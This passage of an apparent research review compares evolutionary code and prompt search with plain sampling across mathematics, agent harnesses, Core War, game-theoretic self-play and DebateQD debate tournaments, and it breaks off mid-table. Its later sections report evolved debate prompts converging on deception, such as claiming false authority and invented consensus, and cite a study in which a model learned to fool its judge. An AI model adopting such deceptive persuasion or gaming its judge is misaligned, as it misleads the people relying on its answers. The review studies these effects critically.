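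Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on ten optimisation tasks from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. Both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. These results come from public test cases, which can mislead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored evolved programs for the same set of tasks on the contests' private cases. Two of four evolutionary systems had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

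The last comparison was with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, on ten such competitions with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six, and independent sampling beat it on only two. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step to both baselines in which the model repaired its program until it worked.

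In the study, at least one baseline matched or beat the evolutionary system in every area. Taking whichever baseline did best in each area favours the baselines somewhat, because a user must choose a method before seeing the results. Sequential sampling, the stronger baseline in the mathematics and the competitions, also builds on earlier attempts. The study is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate rules for choosing parents than against iteration.

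### Restating the problem

One of the nine mathematical problems asks for a function that makes a quantity as small as possible. The usual version builds the function from four fixed components, which leaves three numbers to choose. The record before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound roughly 20 times as much as searching the usual version had, and changing the search algorithm made no difference in either version.

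Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius of the circles in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods reached a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the cap. In such cases, the way the problem is stated limits the best possible result, and even a simple search can reach that limit. The choice of search matters more where no method gets near the limit, as with the kissing number.

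For debate, the equivalent decision is what a candidate may contain. If a candidate can only be a paragraph of style advice, no search over candidates will supply a statistic the debater lacks. Letting candidates include researched evidence, or separate instructions for each speech, might help more than a better way of choosing parents.

### Repeated tests for the leading candidates

Gideoni and colleagues found a different problem when the scores were noisy. They searched for agent scaffolds, programs that call a model several times to answer one question, for example to draft, check and revise a solution. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an evolutionary system called ADAS each tested about 50 to 90 scaffolds on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, with three attempts per question. The final test used the 2025 competition.

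Every method's chosen scaffold lost more than 10 percentage points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, where all of them did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting lost only about 5 points, so harder questions probably explain no more than half of the drop. Much of the rest was the winner's curse. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, their scores on the 2024 questions fell as well. Independent sampling had seemed to find the best scaffold of the three, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared, with a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold having a 49% chance of beating a run of the one found by independent sampling.

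Reducing the standard deviation of every scaffold's measured accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual amount of testing. An evaluation cascade instead gives every candidate a short test and repeats the test only for the leaders. For example, testing 50 debate prompts in 20 debates each takes 1,000 debates, and testing the best ten in 80 more each takes another 800. Testing all 50 in 100 debates each would take 5,000. If the final choice depends only on each prompt's 80 new debates, luck in the first round can't decide the winner, although the best of the ten will still look a little better than it is.

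Gideoni and colleagues retested the top fifth of the scaffolds from independent sampling. They estimate that this cascade costs half as much as testing every scaffold on the larger set. They then chose the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run. It did better on the 2025 questions than any scaffold chosen without the cascade, and about as well as a majority vote of ten. Even with improved selection, the search found nothing better than the majority vote, a rule anyone could write in a line or two.

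### Where an evolutionary run spends its budget

Records of complete runs help explain why simple methods can keep up with evolutionary ones. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and GEPA. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. Half of these copies appeared within about five rounds of the deletion. The share of copied lines grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs.

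The best program was also typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, which a standard optimiser can also do. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and had the optimiser try 24 combinations of settings for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. Evolution was still needed to produce the programs that the optimiser tuned, so the results support stopping evolution earlier and then tuning, rather than skipping it. Speeches and prompts have few numerical settings, so this shortcut would seldom apply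 to them.

### Evolved harnesses at equal budget

A harness is everything in an agent except the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving the harness with test-time scaling, which spends extra computation on the task itself. The comparison used 89 command-line tasks and three models, with a budget of five attempts per task for every method. In one setting the agents had no way to check their answers, and in the other they could use the tests that decide whether a task is solved. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

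| Method | Solved, without tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness adapted to each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared harness was the worst use of the five attempts in both settings. Without tests, it left the agents slightly worse than at the start. With tests, agents solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt with the evolved harness, compared with 67.6% with the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having several attempts.

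This comparison leaves out the main attraction of an evolved harness, which is that it can be reused. Unlike five attempts at one task, a better harness would improve results on every later task without further search. To test this, the researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but there was no sign of one.

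Five rounds may also be too few. In *Beneath the Surface*, a different Wang and colleagues ran the same evolutionary method for longer on similar tasks. Its best agents appeared in rounds 18 and 20, and were 4.4 and 2.1 points more reliable than the originals. Reliability on held-out tasks rose for ten of the study's sixteen agents. *Evo-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that the scores of two models' evolved harnesses kept rising as the search grew from 10 rounds to 20. Neither result shows what independent attempts would have achieved with the larger budget.

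Either evolution or repeated sampling can have lower running costs. In *Beneath the Surface*, eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. But one evolved banking agent solved 56.7% of its tasks at least once in four attempts, while the original solved 54.6% in eight attempts, at a higher total cost. Evolution beats repeated sampling in that case if the agent is used often enough for the savings to cover the cost of the search.

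Evolution did much better on unfamiliar games. The equal-budget study by Wang and colleagues also used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it revised its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it rewrote its harness as it played. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's average from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. On five longer games from another benchmark, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.9 points.

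These agents adapted to each game separately, so the gains don't show whether a harness would help with a new game. The researchers also compared adaptation only with sequential revision. Independent attempts would probably be a weaker baseline in these games, because an agent that forgets everything between attempts has to rediscover the rules each time.

### The case from the developers

Developers of evolutionary systems have mostly defended them by comparing them with one another. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared their system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same model and budget, and theirs found the best solution on six of nine problems. They also removed parts of the system one at a time and concluded that its strongest results depend on the parts working together. This is evidence that design choices matter within evolutionary search,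 but a comparison of three evolutionary systems can't show that any of them beats plain sampling.

ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, Robert Lange, helped Gideoni and colleagues with their ShinkaEvolve runs, so a poor set-up is less likely to explain the results. They also cite a later project by George Tsoukalas and others, several of whom had worked on AlphaEvolve. Tsoukalas and others found that a very simple evolutionary system could compete with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. The simple system still built on earlier attempts, so this result is also stronger evidence against the need for elaborate machinery than against the need for iteration.

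### When iteration should help

Iteration helps most when first attempts rarely succeed. If one attempt solves a task half the time, at least one of five independent attempts will solve it 97% of the time, so evolution can add almost nothing. But when success requires several unlikely ideas at once, a search can accumulate them one at a time, just as it can assemble an exploit from separate habits.

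An evolutionary search can build on partial solutions only if its score rewards partial progress. On a test that only records success, a program with three of four necessary ideas scores zero, the same as a program with none, so the search does not favor it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch for this reason. Georgiev and colleagues had a milder form of the problem when they searched for cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of those that touched, because it rose before any new pair touched.

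The model also needs feedback that shows what to change. In the machine-learning competitions, error messages helped the model fix programs that had failed to run. In the command-line tasks without tests, the agents had only their own assessments of their work, and evolving the harness on that basis lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%.

A single debate speech meets these conditions poorly. Current models usually write a competent speech at the first attempt, and a win-or-lose verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a clear loss. Writing ten drafts and choosing one is therefore a strong alternative to evolving the speech. Evolution is more promising for a strategy that covers a whole debate against a strong opponent, because first attempts may often lose and the transcript shows where the argument failed.

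A search for a reusable debate prompt also runs only once, while best-of-10 writes nine extra drafts for every speech. If the search uses as much computation as writing 2,000 speeches, it would use less than best-of-10 after about 220 speeches, or sooner if judging the drafts is counted. That saving is real only if the prompt improves speeches on new topics by as much as choosing among ten drafts would.

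## Whether evolved strategies beat new opponents

A strategy can win during a search by exploiting the few opponents it meets there. Axelrod suspected this of the programs he evolved against eight fixed opponents. Games with exact rules for winning are good for testing whether evolved strategies also beat new opponents, because judging errors can't affect the results.

### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs fight inside a simulated computer. A simulator puts two or more programs at random places in a ring of 8,000 memory cells, each holding one instruction, and runs one instruction from each program in turn. An instruction called DAT stops any process that reaches it, so a program wins by writing DATs into cells that its opponent is about to run. Some programs scatter DATs across the memory, some copy themselves elsewhere, and some search for the opponent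 before attacking. A program can also start extra processes, and it survives until all its processes have stopped.

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), the small language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated such programs. In a battle between *N* programs over *T* steps, each step is worth *N*/*T* points, which the surviving programs share equally. If one of two programs stops halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The researchers averaged scores over 20 battles with different starting positions, which reduces random error.

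### One specialist for each opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written programs. Of the human programs, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs.

The group result is of little use to anyone who must pick a program before meeting the opponent. It counts a human program as beaten if any specialist beats it, but the experiment includes no method for picking the right specialist in advance. A debater with 294 prompts, one for each known rival, would have the same problem choosing a prompt against a new rival.

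The experiment also doesn't show how much of the group's success came from evolution. A program that the model wrote from scratch beat 1.7% of the human programs on average, and best-of-8 sampling produced a set that collectively beat 22.1%. But evolution ran for 1,000 iterations against every opponent, far more than eight samples. If all the human programs were equally hard to beat, 1,000 fresh samples would almost certainly include a winner against each of them. Some are surely much harder, so the share beaten would be lower, but it could still be far above 22.1%. The 22.1% figure is also uncertain, because eight programs that each beat 1.7% of opponents can beat at most 13.6% between them.

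### Beating every earlier champion

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) replaces the fixed opponent with a growing list. It starts with one program, *w*₀, and evolves a second to beat it. It then evolves a third to do well against both, and so on. In round *t*, the search looks for

$$w_t = \arg\max_w\; E\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

The new program competes against all the earlier champions in the same battle, and the champions never change. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to hold their place among competitors that are also adapting. In each round, the search uses MAP-Elites, with cells defined by how many processes a program starts and how much memory it covers. When Kumar and colleagues put all the candidates into a single cell, each round produced weaker programs.

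The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human program. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human programs and defined a champion's generality as the share of these programs that it beat or tied. The 317 may include some of the starting programs, but each run trained against only one starting program, so the overlap could raise a champion's generality by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

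Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion beat 80.1% of the 317 human-written programs and beat or tied 84.5%. Luck can't explain a score that high against so many opponents, but the researchers picked this program as an example of a strong one, so its score is weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

Progress slows as a run continues. On the logarithmic curves that Kumar and colleagues fitted, each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same improvement, so going from round 10 to round 20 helps only as much as going from round 1 to round 2. Gains shrink partly because the newest champion makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10, so each new round changes the task less.

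The champions from different runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described a program's behaviour by its scores against each human program. Over the rounds, these scores varied less between runs, while the source code varied about as much as before. If the model had kept rewriting the same program, the code would probably have converged too. Selection therefore seems to favour a general way of playing that many different programs can carry out, although the convergence is weak and appears only in averages over many runs.

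Measuring generality takes many simulations, so Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict it from source code alone. A simple statistical model explained 46% of the variation in generality among evolved programs. That might be enough to discard weak candidates before testing them, but a search that selected programs by their predicted generality would again be using an inexact score and would risk over-optimising for it.

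### Why a search can go in circles

A method that needs less computation would train each new program against only the latest champion. In rock-paper-scissors, such a search would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Unlike the cycles in a judge's preferences, this cycle comes from the rules of the game and would remain even if every result were exact.

Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer such cycles among their champions in runs that trained against up to ten earlier champions (the full version of DRQ) than in runs that trained against only the latest one. But generality rose in both kinds of run, so some cycling doesn't rule out progress. The runs with only one opponent could still draw on older champions, because every round began with all the earlier champions among its starting candidates.

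Game theorists have had an answer to this problem since 1951, when George Brown described fictitious play. Each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a sequence that starts with rock might continue with paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors and rock. The choices keep rotating, but recent moves have to outweigh a longer history before each change, and the share of each move approaches one third.

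Those shares form an equilibrium, which in this game is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. Fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if the number of strategies is finite. This guarantee applies only to the average of all the choices, so it would not cover a search that returned only its final champion, which can be as easy to beat as earlier choices.

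Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend this idea to games with too many strategies to list. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Play every strategy found so far against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium for the game in that table, which gives each strategy *π′* a probability σ(*π′*).
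3. Search for a new strategy that does as well as possible against this mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the set.

If *u*(*π*, *π′*) is the average payoff of *π* against *π′*, the third step looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\pi'} \sigma(\pi')\,u(\pi,\pi')$$

Training against only the latest opponent is the special case in which the newest strategy has probability 1. Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the two methods when both start from rock.

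| Round | Reply to the latest strategy | Equilibrium of the strategies so far | PSRO's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Rock only | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper only | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock | One third each | None does better than break even |

In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, PSRO must eventually reach such a stopping point if the third step always finds the best reply. If the best reply scores no better against the mixture than the strategies already found, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game, including the strategies the search never generated.

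A language model may not find the best reply, so if it fails to write a program that beats the mixture, a winning program may still exist. There are also so many possible Core War programs and debate speeches that an exact search could need far more rounds than anyone could run. The guarantee doesn't cover games with three or more players, or games in which both sides can gain.

DRQ omits PSRO's table and equilibrium, so it is simpler but lacks PSRO's guarantee. It scores each program in a battle with several others, where a program can benefit when its rivals destroy each other. The tests against human programs, however, were one-on-one.

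### PSRO with programs written by language models

In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025), Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues used CodeLlama, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for PSRO's third step. The model wrote programs that play checkers. Each run began with three programs and lasted five rounds. In each round, the researchers estimated every pairing's result from 1,000 games and calculated the equilibrium by fictitious play. They then gave the model the code of the whole mixture, and it wrote several possible replies. The reply with the highest win rate against the mixture joined the set.

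After five rounds, the three original programs had a combined probability of about 25% in the equilibrium, averaged over 20 runs. They made up three of the eight programs, so they would have had about 37.5% if the new ones had been no better. This is good evidence that the later programs were stronger within their own population. But Bachrach and colleagues did not test them against outside opponents, so all eight might have lost to an ordinary human-written program.

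*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the missing test against new opponents. Its system also follows PSRO, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the programs over 20 rounds. One game was rock-paper-scissors, repeated 1,000 times per match. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so it can't exploit a predictable one. The test opponents were 43 programs from international competitions, ranging from one that always plays rock to past winners.

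Hennes and colleagues compared several ways of writing the replies. The average result below is throws won minus throws lost per match, and the worst loss is the result against the most damaging of the 43 opponents.

| How the programs were written | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per round, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | 130 | 67 |
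| Up to ten revisions, with opponents' code | 160 | 38 |
| Evolution with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

Information about opponents barely changed the average result, but it cut the worst loss by almost nine-tenths. Strategies evolved with and without that information can therefore perform about equally well on average but differ greatly in how badly a new opponent can beat them.

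AlphaEvolve, the most elaborate of the searches, had the smallest worst loss but also the lowest average of the four methods that used a language model. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the aim of PSRO. As the population improves, weak programs drop out of the equilibrium, so the search gets no reward for exploiting them, though the 43 test programs include many weak ones. AlphaEvolve's worst-case advantage is less certain, because its worst loss varied by about 20 points across the five runs.

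In a small version of poker, AlphaEvolve won the most on average and had the smallest worst loss, 4.4, compared with 9.8 for repeated revision and 19.6 for single attempts. But the methods faced only three test opponents: one that played close to an equilibrium, one that always called and one that folded whenever it could. The methods also used different numbers of model calls, so the results don't show that evolution would beat plain sampling with the same number of calls.

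PSRO can also end up training against a single opponent. If the newest program beats all the others, it takes the whole equilibrium, as paper did in round 2 of the example. Hennes and colleagues found that showing the model only the programs above a minimum share of the equilibrium generally gave worse results than showing it the top five. They suggest that the newest program often held most of the equilibrium, so the model was shown only one opponent and wrote a reply that was too narrow, but they did not test this. A debate search could guard against this problem by always including several earlier opponents, even ones that the current champion beats easily.

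A language model may have seen the test opponents in its training data even if they were kept out of the search. People have written about rock-paper-scissors programs for decades, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini had probably learned common strategies for the game. Their best single program combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and would have placed between second and third in the original competition. Some of its skill may have come from similar programs in the training data rather than from the search.

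### Car Tag and the value of feedback

Prior knowledge may also explain much of the result in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025). In the paper's pursuit game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer that turns slowly has 1,000 time steps to catch a slower evader that can turn freely. GPT-4o wrote programs for both sides until each side had 250.

The researchers compared four methods. The simplest kept one pursuer and one evader and improved each against the other. Another collected programs that were new, whether or not they played well. A quality-diversity version also collected new programs, but when a new program resembled an existing one, it kept only the better of the two. In the fourth method, a baseline, the model saw the previous program but no results, and wrote another.

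No standard set of opponents existed, so Dharna and colleagues tested the programs against a pool drawn from all four methods, plus a few human-designed ones. Programs from the other methods were new to each search, but the same model had written them for the same game. The test is broader than the one in checkers but much narrower than one with 43 independent competition programs.

In a tournament between the best programs, only the quality-diversity method had both strong pursuers and strong evaders. But the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The method that trained against only the latest opponent produced the highest-rated evader, and the baseline without feedback produced pursuers that outperformed two of the human designs. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good pursuit methods from textbooks and public code. If so, Car Tag is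 too easy to show whether competition between programs improves them.

### Tournaments against models and people

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can adapt to an opponent over many rounds. Eight models from 2025 wrote programs to play six games, including Core War, poker and a simulated tank battle. Each pair of models played ten tournaments per game, 1,680 in total. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and between rounds each model could read the records of earlier rounds and rewrite its program.

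The models adapted poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest overall, won 71% of its rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Part of this drop is expected, because losses are more common against stronger opponents. But the records of the models' work also point to a real weakness, since most models often changed their programs without evidence from earlier games, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of the rounds.

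Yang and colleagues also built ladders of human-written programs, with 264 for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble, a game of fighting robots. A model started against the weakest program and had seven rounds to beat each opponent before moving up. The table shows the highest rung each model reached in five attempts, next to its Elo rating from games against other models.

| Model | Core War rating | Core War rung, of 264 | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble rung, of 58 |
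|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

No model finished either ladder, though GPT-5 mini came close on both. The models' ranking on the ladders is nearly the reverse of their ranking against other models. For these four models on these two games, a high rating against other models didn't predict success against programs written by people, although Yang and colleagues consider the two rankings broadly consistent. The ladder test also differs in that a single failure ends a climb, and counting only the best of five attempts favours models with erratic results.

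A climb tests how well the model adapts to each opponent. It doesn't test play against unseen opponents, because the model reads the records of its games against each opponent before trying again. Reaching a high rung also doesn't prove that the final program is good in general, because the model keeps changing the same program throughout the climb and never has to beat the earlier opponents again.

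*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using five opponents in the search and holding out five others. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, programs from ShinkaEvolve won 78.0% of their games against the opponents they had trained on and 34.2% against the new ones. Another system, FAMOU, won 74.3% against its training opponents but had the smallest gap between the two groups. It won more than 70% of its games against eight of the ten opponents, so at least three of those eight were new.

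FAMOU's results make it unlikely that the new opponents were just much harder. Each figure is an average over only three runs, so the 3.7-point gap between the two systems against training opponents could easily be chance. ShinkaEvolve's 43.8-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance. Anyone who chose between the systems by their training results would have picked the one that lost most of its games against new opponents. A debate search runs the same risk if it holds out topics but uses the same opponents for selection and the final test.

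## Evolving debate strategies for persuasion or for truth

Unlike a Core War match, which a simulator settles, a debate is won by convincing a judge, who may pick the wrong side. A search over debate prompts could therefore select for wins or for how often the judge reaches the right answer. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using a system called DebateQD. They concluded that strategies selected for persuasion generalize better to new questions.

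### How DebateQD works

The debates use questions about stories from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Two debaters read the story and defend different answers, only one of which is right. The judge reads the debate but not the story, so it has to rely on the arguments.

Each candidate is a prompt that tells a debater how to argue. The search starts with 35 of them, five for each of seven styles.

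| Style | One of its starting prompts |
|---|---|
| Rationality | "You use logical deduction to win debates" |
| Social proof | "Argue that your point of view is a scientist's consensus" |
| Authority | "You're the thesis director of your opponent" |
| Liking | "Use flattery towards your interlocutor" |
| Emotional appeal | "Your father just died yesterday" |
| Deception | "You invent data" |
| Inept persuasion | "You use incoherent arguments" |

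Each generation has four steps:

1. The program pairs each prompt with the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet met. With 35 prompts, this takes six rounds and about 100 pairings, instead of the 595 needed for every prompt to meet every other.
2. Each pair debates in four arrangements, so that both prompts argue both answers and speak both first and second. The winner is the prompt to which the judge gives the higher probability overall.
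3. The program converts the results into Elo ratings and deletes the worse half of each style.
4. A language model reads the survivors and writes new prompts in the same style.

After 20 generations, the 15 highest-rated prompts go on to the final test. DebateQD is a quality-diversity search because it selects prompts separately within each style, so a strong logical prompt can't replace a weaker emotional one. For inept persuasion, the program deletes the better half of the prompts instead of the worse half. That style's ratings fell steadily, as expected if the tournament ratings reflect debating skill.

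### From winning to helping the judge

In the truth version of the search, each candidate is a pair of prompts scored as a team. The two debaters still defend opposite answers, but both get credit when the judge picks the right one, so the debater defending the wrong answer helps its team by losing. The program rates each team as if the question were its opponent, so a correct verdict counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one.

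The instructions for writing new prompts differed between the persuasion and truth versions, although Reedi and colleagues present fitness as the only change. They asked the model for a prompt that was "as persuasive as possible" in the persuasion version, and for a pair that was "more truth-seeking" in the truth version. Selection also acted on single prompts in one version and on pairs in the other. Any difference in the results could come partly from these additional changes.

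### Gaps between training and test questions

Reedi and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They ran searches with 3, 5, 10 and 100 training questions and tested the results on the same number of new ones. Their main measure is the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on the test questions, in percentage points.

| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
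|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of 12 conditions. The headline figure of 13.94 points comes from the 7B model with three training questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's gap was smaller by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 for the 72B model, but larger by 1.6 for the 32B model. Persuasion's average advantage across the three models fell from 8.5 points with three questions to 0.7 with 100.

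The 95% intervals for the two gaps don't overlap in six conditions, and all six favour persuasion. One of these is the 72B model with 100 questions, so the effect isn't limited to tiny question sets. But the intervals reflect variation among the selected strategies and don't account for which questions were chosen. With three questions for training and three for testing, a different draw of stories could change the gap a lot.

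A lower gap isn't always better, either. The 72B model's gap of −7.1 means the judge did better on the test questions than on the training questions, probably because the test questions were easier. If a gap closer to zero is better, persuasion has the better gap in 9 of the 12 conditions.

The gap also doesn't measure how accurate the judge was. A prompt so confusing that the judge had to guess would score about 50% on both the training and test questions, leaving almost no gap. Test accuracy matters more, and the case for persuasion is weaker on that measure. Reedi and colleagues report that truth selection often gave higher accuracy on the training questions, while persuasion "frequently matches or exceeds" it on the test questions. They plot these accuracies but calculate intervals only for the gaps. The result supports the modest conclusion that selecting for wins did not lower test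 accuracy much, even though it didn't use the right answers. That would be useful where nobody has an answer key.

### Better reasoning or a by-product of selection

Reedi and colleagues think the gaps are smaller because a debater who has to persuade must give reasons, which carry over to new questions, whereas a search for correct answers can succeed by memorising patterns.

The winner's curse offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Suppose 100 equally good teams each lead the judge to the right answer 60% of the time, and each debates three training questions once. About 22 teams will get all three right by luck. The best 15 will have a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of about 60%, though none of them has memorised anything. If each team debated 100 training questions instead, the gap between training and test accuracy for the best 15 would be about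 8 points. DebateQD's gaps should be smaller than in these examples because it repeats debates and all teams face the same easy and hard questions, but they should have the same cause.

Selecting for wins doesn't inflate accuracy in this direct way. A prompt that wins a question from both sides gains rating points, but the judge was right in only half of those debates. Luck should instead inflate the prompt's win rate, which may well fall on new questions. Reedi and colleagues measured both searches by accuracy, which only the truth search had selected for. This explanation is an inference from the experiment's design. They did not test it, but could do so by comparing win rates on the training and test questions.

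The results only partly fit the explanation. For the 7B model, the truth search's gap shrank from 11.7 points with three questions to 0.2 with 100, as expected if luck caused the gap. The 72B model's gaps show no such decline.

A similar difference appeared when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning. When the reward came from an exact check of the answer, it was much higher on training questions than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from a weaker model acting as judge. The researchers don't know why. The exact check still produced the best peak accuracy on new questions, at 77.3%, against 74.7% for debate in front of the judge and 72.6% for the judge alone. A small gap can therefore occur with lower accuracy, and with the judge alone it stayed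 small even while the model was learning to fool the judge.

### Longer prompts and claims of authority

The evolved prompts became much longer. In one run with the 72B model, the average rationality prompt grew from about 10 words to more than 200, and its language became more complex. The prompts may have grown because longer ones contain more useful instructions, or because models tend to expand text when they rewrite it. A judge's preference for long speeches is a less likely cause here, because the debaters had instructions to keep each argument under 150 words regardless of prompt length.

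In a single run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality was the strongest style for most of the search, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. A lead that appears so late in one run could be noise, though the deceptive prompts had clearly improved.

Reedi and colleagues also print the deception prompts from one search at several stages. "You invent data" had the lowest initial rating of the five, 332, and both it and "You lie" were gone by generation 5. The remaining prompts built on two other starting prompts, which told the debater to exaggerate its qualifications and to claim falsely that everyone agreed. By generation 20, all five prompts told the debater to present itself as a leading authority, usually by citing its achievements and a broad consensus. Their ratings ranged from 614 to 663. A language model has no career to cite, and there is seldom an expert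 consensus on the plot of a particular short story, so a debater following these prompts would have to make things up.

By then the five prompts were nearly identical and would have fitted just as well under authority or social proof. The program kept the seven labels separate but did not check that the prompts under them still described different ways of arguing.

Despite these prompts, judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters' prompts had higher Elo ratings. In a run with the 7B model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions was 0.89. That figure includes the inept prompts, which the search had evolved to lose, so it may mostly reflect the difference between those prompts and the rest.

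The accuracy test could also hide the harm deception does. Both debaters use the same prompt, so if each claims to be the leading authority, the claims may cancel out. A deceptive debater with the wrong answer might do much better against an honest opponent. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective, because doing so can reward deception.

### Evolved prompts against generated ones

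Reedi and colleagues used a baseline called StaticGen to test whether a model needs feedback from tournaments to write good debate prompts. They gave the model a few of the starting prompts from each style and had it write 385 prompts, as many as a full run of DebateQD produces, without telling it which ones won.

With the inept style excluded, DebateQD's prompts had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for StaticGen's. If the ratings come from a shared tournament, DebateQD's prompts would win about 68% of debates against StaticGen's. They were also more varied, as their average difference in meaning from one another was 0.366, compared with 0.296 for StaticGen's.

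This is decent evidence that the feedback helped, since both methods had the same budget. It tells us less about best-of-N, which would keep only StaticGen's strongest prompts. Those might do as well as DebateQD's strongest even though StaticGen's average is lower. The ratings also measure only wins, so we can't tell from them whether StaticGen's prompts would have led the judge to the right answer just as often.

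### How a debater can win more without informing the judge

Persuasion helps the judge only if it helps the right side more than the wrong side. Suppose a prompt has one Elo rating when a debater uses it to defend right answers and another when a debater uses it to defend wrong ones. If both debaters use it, the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings. The table gives an invented example.

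| | Rating with right answer | Rating with wrong answer | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50 | 0 | 57% |
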